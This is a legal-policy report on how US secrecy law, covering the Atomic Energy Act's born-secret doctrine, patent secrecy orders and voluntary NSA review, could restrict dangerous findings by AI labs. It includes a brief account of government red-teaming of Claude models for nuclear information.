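**(a) Nuclear design detail.** The executive order hardly matters here, because the Atomic Energy Act governs instead.

**(b) The cipher weakness.** An agency can classify its own analysis and would probably restrict its copy of the report, but it can't classify the lab's notes under the order as it stands. A researcher who published after the NSA had restricted the finding would face some legal risk under section 798.

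**(c) The pathogen protocol.** The order applies in the same way, but section 798 does not, because the protocol has nothing to do with codes. Prosecutors would have to show that the protocol falls under the general provisions on national defense information. The government's power to keep the protocol secret is therefore weaker than its power over the cipher attack, even though the protocol could kill far more people.

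**(d) The training method** is the least promising candidate for classification. An official would have to describe a harm to national security and tie it to a general commercial technique, and the lab would still own the technique. For now, the method's secrecy depends mostly on the lab's security and its employees' confidentiality agreements.

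## When does the Atomic Energy Act make AI work secret from the start?

The Atomic Energy Act can cover a private lab's finding even when the executive order would not, but only if the finding concerns nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or nuclear energy. Under the Energy Department's reading of the act, a weapon design detail in a model's answer could be secret before anyone at the lab had seen it. Government lawyers have had doubts since the 1940s about how far Congress meant the act to apply to private work. The only lawsuit over this question, against a magazine in 1979, ended without settling it.

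### How "all data" came to mean born secret

The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material
- the use of that material to produce energy

Data that the government has declassified or moved to another category falls outside the definition. Congress adopted this wording in 1954. The 1946 version was almost the same, but it didn't mention weapon design, and it let officials release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. Since 1954, officials have had more room to release data because the test is whether publication would pose an "undue risk."

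The definition doesn't mention who produced the data or require anyone to classify it, which is the basis for the born-secret reading. The Act never uses the phrase "born secret" and, as Quist points out, doesn't even call Restricted Data classified. It only describes how to declassify the data, which implies that the data was already classified.

Richard Hewlett, then the Energy Department's chief historian, traced the idea of "born classified" information to the Manhattan Project in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations published with its 1980 report. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, took over hundreds of thousands of the project's secret documents, which needed review before release. "Born classified" fairly described those files, and the Commission gradually extended the concept to the ideas of people outside the program.

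### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

The evidence is mixed on whether Congress meant the 1946 Act to cover private work. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the Senate committee drafting the law that the Espionage Act didn't stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered. Congress therefore knew about the gap, but the new law didn't expressly close it. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work. He admitted that this reading had difficulties and suggested an amendment to cover data "whatever the source of origin." The Commission forwarded the letter to Congress, which did nothing.

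The question mattered little in the 1950s, because companies that worked with Restricted Data did so under contracts or agreements that imposed the Commission's rules. It became urgent in 1960, when several companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Commission's staff later drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would have required people to get a permit before sharing Restricted Data they had developed privately.

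In 1965 Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went through the Act section by section and doubted that it authorized such a rule. He expected that Congress would have mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private data. One section that the Commission relied on only stated a policy. Another allowed rules to protect data that a person "received" in connection with an authorized activity, which is an odd word for something the person invented. Franklin Parks, a lawyer at the Commission, conceded that these arguments had merit but thought Barrett had ignored the fear of losing "the secret of the bomb" that had shaped the law. Justice Department officials eventually said they could accept the rule if the Commission removed the references to criminal penalties.

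Outside lawyers were harder to persuade. The New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private people's rights, and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the rule would be a prior restraint. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, sent the legal questions out for more study, and they never issued the rule.

Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article also appears in the House report, thought the Act's definition might be broad enough to cover private data, in which case the criminal penalties for communicating it would apply. But she found nothing in the Act that let officials impose security rules, such as staff clearances, on a company with no government ties. Under a provision added in 1954, the Commission can restrict information only where a law grants it that power. On this view, the government could prosecute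 an AI lab for giving a bomb design to the wrong person, but could not order the lab to take its uncleared staff off the project beforehand.

Cheh's reading of the security powers seems stronger, since the Commission itself spent five years trying to write the missing rule. It is harder to tell whether the definition covers private data. The word "all" suggests that it does, but the legislative record doesn't mention private data, which counts against the government's reading.

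### What the law punishes

The main offenses are in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and the sections that follow it, including *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

| Offense | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data, with intent | Anyone | Intent to injure the US or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
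| Communicating Restricted Data, with reason to believe | Anyone | Reason to believe the data will be used to injure the US or give a foreign nation an advantage | Ten years and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the US or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to someone not authorized to receive it | Mainly current and former government employees, contractors, licensees and their staff | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

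Prosecutors could rarely show that an AI company wanted to injure the United States, so the realistic charge against a lab with no government ties is communicating data with reason to believe that someone will use it to do harm. Even that charge would be difficult to prove. Representative Paul McCloskey wrote in the House report that, at hearings in March 1980, the Justice Department and the FBI had offered little hope of convicting private citizens under the Act.

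The disclosure offense carries only a fine, but it applies even if the person didn't expect the disclosure to cause harm. As written, it covers contractors of any federal agency and their employees, so it could cover a lab that sells a chatbot to the Pentagon, even if the contract has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

Merely possessing Restricted Data isn't a crime. Energy Department officials confirmed this to Congress in 1980, and the House committee concluded that private citizens don't have to submit what they have for review. Inventors are a partial exception. Anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must either apply for a patent or report it to the department. The committee said they had six months to do so.

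A separate section of the U.S. Code also allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop a person who is "about to engage" in a violation. The government used this power in 1979 to block the hydrogen bomb article. An injunction is probably a greater threat than prosecution to a lab that plans to release a model's weights, because the government would want to act before anyone could download them.

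### The Energy Department's rules on private data

The department's current regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), assert the authority over private data that the Commission's staff had tried to write into Part 26. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and can't delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but it needn't reveal any details.

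A signed decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that data is born secret, because if the data has been secret since someone first wrote it down, the secretary has nothing left to decide. Quist raised a similar objection to the 1998 version of these rules, arguing that under the Act, officials can recognize that data fits the definition or declassify it, but cannot make it Restricted Data. The current rules partly resolve the conflict by presuming that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until an official has ruled on it.

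A lab that found a bomb design in its logs would be wise to treat it as secret immediately. But if prosecutors charged the lab for something it did before the secretary signed anything, the lab could argue that the department's rules had not yet classified the information.

The regulations also limit what officials should classify. Officials must consider, among other things, whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would discredit the system, whether it would help terrorists or potential adversaries, and whether publication would benefit the public. As under the executive order, they may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. The regulations presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired weapons, are secret, along with the critical steps in making nuclear material. Basic science and most information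 about civilian power reactors are presumed unclassified. A model can therefore explain fission to a student, but an answer that gave the dimensions and materials of a working nuclear device would probably be Restricted Data.

These rules may expire. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would end them five years after July 13, 2026, unless the department extends them, although it promised to withdraw the rule if it received significant adverse comments. The Act would still apply after they expired, and private researchers could be worse off because a senior official would no longer have to sign the decision personally.

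### Private work that the government has classified

The clearest case is SILEX, a privately developed process that uses lasers to enrich uranium. On June 26, 2001, the secretary of energy determined that certain information about it was Restricted Data. Quist describes this as the first classification of private data under the 1998 rules.

The government had also classified other private nuclear work. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, corrected its initial report that SILEX was unique. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's Office of Classification, recalled at least one other case, involving a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation, another way of using lasers to sort isotopes. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the office, remembered that the government had also considered some of KMS Fusion's technology classified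 in the early 1970s.

KMS was a private group in Michigan that wanted to use lasers to heat small pellets of fuel until they underwent fusion. It consulted the Atomic Energy Commission about the research in late 1969. The same physics had possible uses in hydrogen bombs, and Part 26 had failed earlier that year, so the Commission went back to negotiating contracts that involved no money but gave it a legal basis for controlling the data. The government also treated a patent application by Keith Brueckner of KMS as Restricted Data until 1974.

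In the mid-to-late 1960s, the Commission went beyond asking for secrecy and asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges. They complied. In 1972 it published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to inform it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise on classification.

All of these cases involved new technology for enriching uranium or producing fusion. Secrecy News distinguishes them from disputes with authors like Howard Morland, who wrote the hydrogen bomb article, because those authors described what the government had already discovered and classified. A weapon design detail produced by a model would probably be like the contents of Morland's article, since a model is more likely to reconstruct an old secret than to discover a new one. That could make the government's case easier, because officials could say that the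 information was already Restricted Data and that the secretary had no new private data to rule on.

The case of the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips is often cited as a precedent for AI, but it isn't clear what the government did. In 1976 Phillips set out to show that an undergraduate could design an atomic bomb on paper. According to Briefly's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*, he used textbooks, declassified reports and inquiries to companies selling relevant equipment, and the physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to advise the project on the condition that he would not provide any classified information.

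Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. Other evidence for this is hard to find. Neither of the classification officials quoted by Secrecy News mentioned Phillips, and McCloskey didn't include him among the people whose writings the department had recently classified. These omissions don't prove much, because the officials were speaking from memory and McCloskey was concerned with events around the 1979 lawsuit. The accounts may also differ because, on the born-secret reading, the paper could have been Restricted Data without any official decision. The claim that the government formally classified the paper is best treated as unconfirmed.

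Dmitri Rotow's case is better documented. In 1978 Rotow, a Harvard student, wrote a paper based on a weapon document found in the public library at Los Alamos, and the department classified the paper. The following year it also classified an 18-page letter about hydrogen bombs by Chuck Hansen, a private citizen who had worked from published material. A newspaper printed the letter anyway, and the government dropped its case against the magazine.

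### Does the doctrine fit an AI model?

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it put them together from public sources. They also say the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs.

They distinguish between models by how companies release them. If anyone can download the weights and retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves, or at least the part that holds the information, might be born secret. If the company keeps the weights and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the outputs are secret.

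**Communication.** A model can't commit the offense, because the law punishes people and organizations. The obvious defendant is the company whose servers send the answer to the user. The company could argue that it didn't communicate the data because nobody there knew what the answer contained. But the Act also covers someone who "transmits" data, and a person can transmit a document without reading it. The magazine in the 1979 case argued that publishing wasn't communicating, and lost. Cheh, who was otherwise sympathetic to private researchers, agreed with the government on that point. The company's ignorance would help it more in disputing intent.

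Zhang and Henderson think AI companies may have supplied some of the evidence of intent against themselves. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The judge in the 1979 case also seemed to infer from the article's danger that the magazine had reason to expect harm.

This is probably enough to worry a company's lawyers, but it seems weak grounds for a conviction. The Act requires reason to believe that the data "will" be used to cause injury, and a general warning about future models is weak evidence about a particular answer. The 1979 ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. A company that tested its model and filtered the answers could also cite those efforts as evidence that it didn't expect harm. Its position would be much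 worse if government experts had told it that a model reliably revealed weapon designs and it released the weights anyway.

A user can be guilty even if the company isn't. Someone who used a model to get a design to help a foreign government would be acquiring Restricted Data with the necessary intent, but a student who received the same answer by accident would lack that intent.

**Weights.** The Energy Department's rules distinguish information, meaning facts or knowledge, from the "matter" that holds it. Classified matter is anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A model's weight file is electronic, so if a simple question makes the model recite a secret design, the file arguably reveals that design and is classified matter.

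The argument is weaker if the model hasn't memorized the design but could work it out with effort and luck. A clever physicist might also be able to derive a secret from a textbook, but nobody would call the textbook classified. It may be hard to tell in practice whether a model has memorized a design, since its knowledge isn't normally stored in a separate block of weights that an inspector could examine or remove.

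Public documents can still contain Restricted Data, as Rotow found on a library shelf. Under the department's rules, an unauthorized release doesn't automatically declassify anything. A model trained on a large part of the internet might therefore have memorized secrets without the company knowing.

Zhang and Henderson's distinction between open and filtered models also needs adjusting. A filter changes what reaches the user, but not the information in the model file. If downloadable weights would be Restricted Data, the same weights on a company's private server should be too. The company would be in a better position because it could keep the file without communicating its secrets, and possession isn't an offense. But it might not be protected if it sent the weights to a foreign subsidiary or let a contractor use the unfiltered model.

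### How can a lab test for secrets it isn't allowed to know?

A lab that wants to stop its model from revealing nuclear secrets must first find out whether the model can produce any. Without access to classified information, the lab's staff can't reliably tell a real design from a plausible mistake. If they draw out a real one, they have created a record containing Restricted Data, and they may be communicating that data whenever they share the transcript. Asking a cleared acquaintance won't help either, because the Department of Energy forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm whether suspected secrets in published material are accurate or classified. They would presumably have to be just as careful with a transcript.

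Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, solved much of this problem by taking the model to the people with clearances. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet (deliberately trying to make it give harmful answers) since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Marina Favaro of Anthropic told WIRED, in remarks quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, that the NNSA then tested later Claude models in its own secure cloud and gave the company feedback.

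Under this arrangement, any dangerous answers appear on government computers, in front of people authorized to read them. Giving the company feedback is harder. Telling it to block a certain kind of question is useful and may be safe, but the fact that the third answer was correct could itself be secret. Uncleared engineers may therefore have to fix a problem without seeing a full example of it.

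Anthropic and the NNSA also worked on a classifier, a program that looks for dangerous nuclear conversations. If developers trained such a program on real weapon designs, its weights might raise the same legal question as the model's. They could instead train it on unclassified signs that a user is trying to build a weapon, but it would then probably miss some carefully worded questions and block some innocent ones.

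In October 2024 the Biden administration directed that this kind of testing become more systematic. It called for facilities to run both classified and unclassified tests, some using Restricted Data, and for secure ways to transfer companies' models to the government. Zhang and Henderson want the government to go further and publish clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy. They argue that private conversations may work for a few large labs, but smaller developers also need a way to get their models checked. The need is greatest before an open-weight release, because a company can't recall the weights afterward.

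The benefit of this secrecy depends on who is trying to build a bomb. The WIRED article pointed out that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. A model might matter more to a small group with less expertise, but the group would still need plutonium or enriched uranium. Phillips concluded in the 1970s that governments should guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson also wonder whether governments should put more effort into stopping the later steps toward a weapon if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

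### The Act covers nuclear content, not AI methods

The Act covers only one of the four example findings, the nuclear design detail in (a). Its definition depends on the subject of the data, not on how dangerous the data is or how a lab produced it.

**(a) The nuclear design detail** is probably Restricted Data if it is specific enough and officials have not declassified it. The lab may keep the answer but should restrict access to it and contact the Energy Department. The SILEX case suggests the same would be true if a model invented a better way to enrich uranium, even if the lab was only interested in fuel for power stations.

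**(b) The cipher weakness** is mathematics, which the department presumes to be unclassified, so the general attack would not be secret from the start. An analysis showing how the attack would defeat a US nuclear weapon's locks might be, because the department presumes that such weapons' vulnerabilities to sabotage or unauthorized use are Restricted Data.

**(c) The pathogen protocol** falls outside the Act.

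**(d) The training method** also falls outside the Act. A method doesn't become Restricted Data just because someone could use it to train a model that knows about bombs, any more than a general physics course does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but Congress would have to pass a new law to extend the Act to that research.

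## What can a patent secrecy order stop, and what does it miss?

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies keep an invention in any field secret, even if a company developed it with its own money and owns it outright. The government mostly lacks this power over private research under the executive order and the Atomic Energy Act. But the power begins only when someone applies for a patent, and AI labs have good reasons not to apply.

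### From application to secrecy order

In exchange for a patent, an inventor has to explain publicly how the invention works. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, according to its *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*. The agency's Licensing and Review unit screens every application well before then. This includes provisional applications, the preliminary filings inventors use to secure an early filing date, according to USPTO.report's *What is the role of Licensing and Review*.

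The screeners work from lists of sensitive technologies that the defense agencies supply. When an application matches, the USPTO shows it to the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or another agency that the president has designated, such as the Department of Homeland Security. DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews* describes how, inside the Pentagon, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) circulates the application to the armed services and sends back a joint recommendation. Few applications are referred to the agencies. In fiscal 1979, the patent office received 107,409, referred 4,829 and issued 243 secrecy orders.

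Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order if an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security." If the government has a property interest in the invention, as it may when it funded the work, the interested agency only has to believe that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

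An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely, as long as it determines each time that the national interest still requires secrecy. Most orders are renewed year after year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy. Gerald Ross applied for a patent on an anti-jamming device in 1977 and received it in 2014, after a secrecy order held it up. Orders in effect during a war or a declared national emergency don't need yearly renewal. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept orders in force without review until 1979.

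The owner can petition to have the order lifted or changed, but the USPTO forwards the petition to the defense agency for a decision, according to its *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026). After a refusal, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the secretary of commerce. Only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order was lifted before the secretary ruled.

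Someone who knows about an order and willfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, under the provisions reprinted in USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses* (2022). The commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the owner loses the patent and any claim to compensation.

Inventors can't legally avoid this system by filing abroad first. Seeking a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States requires a license from the USPTO, unless the inventor has already filed a US application and waited six months without receiving a secrecy order. A US application counts as a request for the license. A lab that hasn't filed a US application must send the office a copy of the material with its license request. Willfully filing abroad without a required license carries the same criminal penalties as violating a secrecy order, and the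 inventor can lose the US patent.

An invention made at a lab's London office doesn't need the American license, and the USPTO's rules keep applications on foreign inventions away from the US defense agencies. But under a NATO agreement, a secrecy order in one member country can lead to a matching order in another when the owner applies for a patent there.

### What the owner may still do

A secrecy order covers the invention itself, not just the patent application. According to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), the owner may not describe the invention in any form to people who didn't already know about it, including the owner's employees, except as the order permits. Some types of order permit more disclosure than others.

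| Type of order | When agencies use it | What the owner may do | New in fiscal 2023 | New in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, export control | Unclassified technology with critical military or space uses | Share it for legitimate business in the US, and file in certain allied countries | 84 | 145 |
| Type II, classified | Classified or classifiable material, if the owner has a Defense Department security agreement | Share it under the rules for classified contracts | 8 | 103 |
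| Type III, general | Cases that the other two don't fit, including classifiable material whose owner has no security agreement | Tell nobody new without the commissioner's written consent, though many orders include a permit that relaxes this | 26 | 102 |

Agencies outside the Defense Department were responsible for the few remaining orders, seven in 2023 and six in 2024.

An AI lab without a security agreement would probably receive a Type III order if its invention was classifiable. It could petition for permission to tell particular people about the invention, and the petition should explain any clearances those people hold. A general permit for routine sharing ordinarily requires clearances high enough for any material involved, so a lab with no cleared staff could struggle to add engineers to the project.

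The rules would be especially awkward for a lab with an international staff. If an American colleague already knows about the invention, the owner must warn them about the order and the penalties. If a foreign colleague in the United States knows, the owner must not mention the order and must give the USPTO that person's name and address. The criminal penalty applies only to someone who knows about the order, so the foreign colleague who hasn't been told could publish the invention without incurring that penalty.

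The Act restricts disclosure rather than use. A Navy patent lawyer explained the difference to Congress in 1950 using a ship's paint. The lawyer said the Navy could give someone a barrel of the paint and defy them to work out the recipe in any reasonable time, but a patent application for it was "a book which tells the complete story."

### Who receives secrecy orders?

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the USPTO figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted only 40. Nearly all of the increase came from orders requested by the Navy (up from 55 to 168), the Air Force (43 to 113) and the Defense Technology Security Administration (two to 46). The NSA requested two, after requesting none in the previous four years.

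The number of secrecy orders varies enough from year to year to make older summaries misleading. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) put the total at about 50 orders a year out of 600,000 applications, which is close to the 45 orders of fiscal 2020 but far below the 2024 figure.

Fiscal 2025 seems to have been quieter. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article that now includes later figures, reports 102 new orders and 30 lifted. *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion among patent specialists, gives a total of 6,543 orders in effect. Neither source is official, but adding the new orders to the 2024 total and subtracting the lifted ones gives exactly 6,543. Figures for fiscal 2026 don't appear to be public.

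Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most secrecy orders apply to inventions developed with government involvement. The others, which officials call "John Doe" orders, apply to private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest, so they are the ones that matter for a lab with no government ties. There were 39 John Doe orders in fiscal 2017, 25 in fiscal 2023, none in 2024 and reportedly 18 in 2025. The large increase in total secrecy orders in 2024 therefore doesn't suggest that agencies were targeting private research.

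No secrecy order on an AI or machine-learning invention appears to be publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the published statistics don't list technologies and owners can't describe inventions that are under an order. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government hadn't released its current criteria for imposing orders, so an agency could have added AI methods to its criteria without telling the public.

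### Criteria, delay and compensation

In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the patent secrecy system was "heavily weighted against private inventors" who worked outside defense. These inventors had to choose between publishing without patent protection and applying for a patent that the government might suppress.

The committee's main objection to the criteria was that an order depended on an agency head's opinion, which nobody above the agency reviewed. The executive order on classification at least required officials to reasonably expect damage. Agency heads had also delegated the decision far down the ranks. The committee wanted Congress to set a standard that agencies would have to show they had met, and either make agency heads request orders personally or let someone review the requests. It also wanted Congress to consider letting the commissioner refuse.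 The law still relies on the agency's opinion, and the commissioner still has to issue the order.

Delays affected both the screening of patent applications and the lifting of secrecy orders. A new processing step in 1979 increased the backlog of applications awaiting security screening from 17,300 to about 27,000, which left the agencies less time before applicants could file abroad. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application stayed in force until 1975.

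The Act entitles owners to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. They can apply once the USPTO tells them that it would grant the patent if not for the order. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, if the owner and the agency can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. An owner who waits for the patent instead of applying for compensation can sue after the patent is issued.

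The committee called this right "more illusory than real." Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. Ten were denied. Some payments were large, such as the $1 million that International Telephone and Telegraph received in 1961 for past use of a radar invention, but those cases involved government use of the technology as well as secrecy. Defense agencies argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only intended customer and didn't use the invention. If an inventor had other customers in mind, the order prevented them from describing the invention to the buyers who could have shown what it was worth.

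A more recent case suggests that compensation claims are still slow. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, received a secrecy order in 2009 on a method of spraying liquid from an aircraft to confuse anti-aircraft weapons. FBI agents visited their home to stress how serious the order was, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*, and the couple took five years to exhaust the compensation process. They sued in 2014, arguing among other things that the Act violated the First Amendment. The government settled the next year for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, so the case left the constitutional question undecided.

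### Why the Act barely touches AI labs

A lab can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Many of its most valuable methods are easier to protect as trade secrets, because competitors can't see how the lab trained a model that runs on its own servers. A patent application would eventually make the method public. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection.

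Publishing a paper doesn't trigger the Act either. In 1978, the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order on a cipher device. The NSA's director said that if Davida had published in academic journals, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order." Even after filing, an applicant can publish until an order arrives. An agency could still request an order after publication, but the owner could then argue that it was futile.

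The Act therefore works best against a company that wants to protect an invention and is willing to wait for a patent. It does little to stop a researcher who wants to publish a dangerous result immediately, and nothing to prevent theft from a lab's servers.

There are exceptions. A lab might want a patent to license a method or to keep a former employee from taking it to a competitor. A university collaborator might also, as Davida did, assign the rights to a research foundation that routinely files for patents. If two labs apply for patents on the same method, an order on the first application also covers any significant part of it that appears in the second.

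### What if a lab files and then receives an order?

Suppose a lab applies for a patent on a new training method while using the method to build its main commercial model, and receives a Type III order four months later. Staff who already know the method can probably keep using it, since the Act doesn't forbid use. The lab can probably also keep selling access to the model, because customers who see only its answers don't learn how the lab trained it.

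The order would restrict the lab more as it tried to share its work more widely. Without permission, the lab couldn't explain the method to new hires, a cloud provider or a company that wanted to license it. The Act also forbids disclosing "material information" about the invention, which a technical report on the model might contain. If outside researchers could reconstruct the method from the model's weights, releasing them would be riskier than selling access to the model.

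A secrecy order would do more harm to a product that reveals its own workings. The inventor David Pelton Moore applied for a patent on a rubber-based explosive in 1955, while negotiating with the United Mine Workers and a group of Baltimore investors. The order lasted about a year, but according to Moore, both deals fell through because of it. AI changes so quickly that competitors might make a lab's product obsolete before an order of that length ended.

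An applicant can't escape a secrecy order by withdrawing the application. Patent officials told the House committee that an order stays in force until they lift it or it lapses, which the committee thought raised serious due process questions. The applicant has a better chance by asking the agency which details are sensitive and offering to delete them, but this works only if a skilled reader could still make and use the invention from the remaining text.

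The lab might also be unable to claim compensation. Agencies can request a secrecy order on something that isn't patentable, but the right to compensation begins only when the USPTO finds it patentable. If the examiner rejects the application, the lab has to appeal to keep it pending, but the USPTO normally won't schedule a hearing until the secrecy order ends.

### The four example findings

None of the four findings would come under the Act just because a lab had made it. The nuclear design detail (a) is the least affected, since the lab has no reason to patent it and the Atomic Energy Act already covers it. Restricted Data wouldn't be released when a secrecy order expired.

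The lab probably wouldn't try to patent the cipher weakness (b), and might fail if it did, because abstract mathematics isn't patentable. A patent application for a product that fixes the weakness is more likely. The NSA could then seek a secrecy order on the fix, particularly if the application explained the attack to show why the product was needed.

The Act could apply to the pathogen protocol (c) even though the Atomic Energy Act doesn't. If a company included the protocol in a patent application for a vaccine or a laboratory process, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security could ask for a secrecy order. The Act wouldn't affect someone who posted the protocol online without applying for a patent.

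Of these findings, a lab would be most likely to patent the training method (d), though it would more likely keep it as a trade secret. If the lab did file, an agency could seek a secrecy order only if it concluded that disclosure would harm national security. A benefit to a foreign competitor would not be enough. In 2012 the USPTO asked for comments on whether to withhold patents whose publication would hurt the country's economic security, but the statute still covers only national security.

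## What can the government obtain by request or pressure?

Even when no secrecy law lets the government demand something, it can often get it by asking. In the early 1980s cryptographers agreed to show the NSA their papers before publication, and in 2026 AI labs reportedly paused a whole line of research at the agency's request. Requests are more persuasive when officials can penalize refusal, which they can do to AI labs mainly through export controls. In June 2026, after Anthropic reportedly declined to pause a release, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of the company's models offline for nineteen days.

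### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, about a symposium it was planning. The speakers included Stanford researchers working on public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Meyer warned that presenting the papers could expose the speakers and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only a home address, and his NSA job came to light later.

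The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. But *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer's unofficial threat led some graduate students to have their faculty advisers present their papers, to make sure the universities would back them legally. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted alone.

The following year the NSA did act officially, through the patent system. It obtained the secrecy order on George Davida's cipher device and another on an inexpensive voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and a few other inventors in Seattle planned to sell. Both orders drew protests and press coverage. The government lifted Davida's in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October.

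The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He defended the scrambler order, which he had personally approved on the principle that "we should err on the side of national security" after the agency's reviewers disagreed. After the protests, the NSA required a board of senior employees to agree to any new order. The House Committee on Government Operations noted with approval that by 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of which covered inventions more than 40 years old.

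### How the voluntary review worked

In October 1978, NSA director Inman told the journal *Science* that the government could not classify private research beyond what patent and export law allowed, and indicated that the agency would like authority similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act. In April 1977, two NSA staff members had told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, that a presidential directive already gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The NSF officials replied that they had checked and no such directive covered research. The NSA staff remarked that they "would have to get a law passed." The House committee later found no law, policy or regulation that supported the staff's claim.

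No such law followed, and the NSA turned to funding and negotiation. In August 1980 the NSF told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it wouldn't fund parts of a research proposal, because the NSA wanted to pay for the work itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency might classify his results and cut off the funds if he objected. The NSF approved the grant that December, but its terms required Adleman to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different wording before Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer there, received a grant.

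The American Council on Education, an association of universities, had meanwhile formed the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making review compulsory but rejected the idea, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought or received a clearance for the job. They recommended a voluntary trial instead:

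1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any changes, deletions or delay it wants.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the publisher remain free to ignore the result.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about actual systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be the first step toward a compulsory one.

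By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. According to Wallerstein, the NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. No later count appears to be public. *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (National Research Council, 1996) describes the scheme as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

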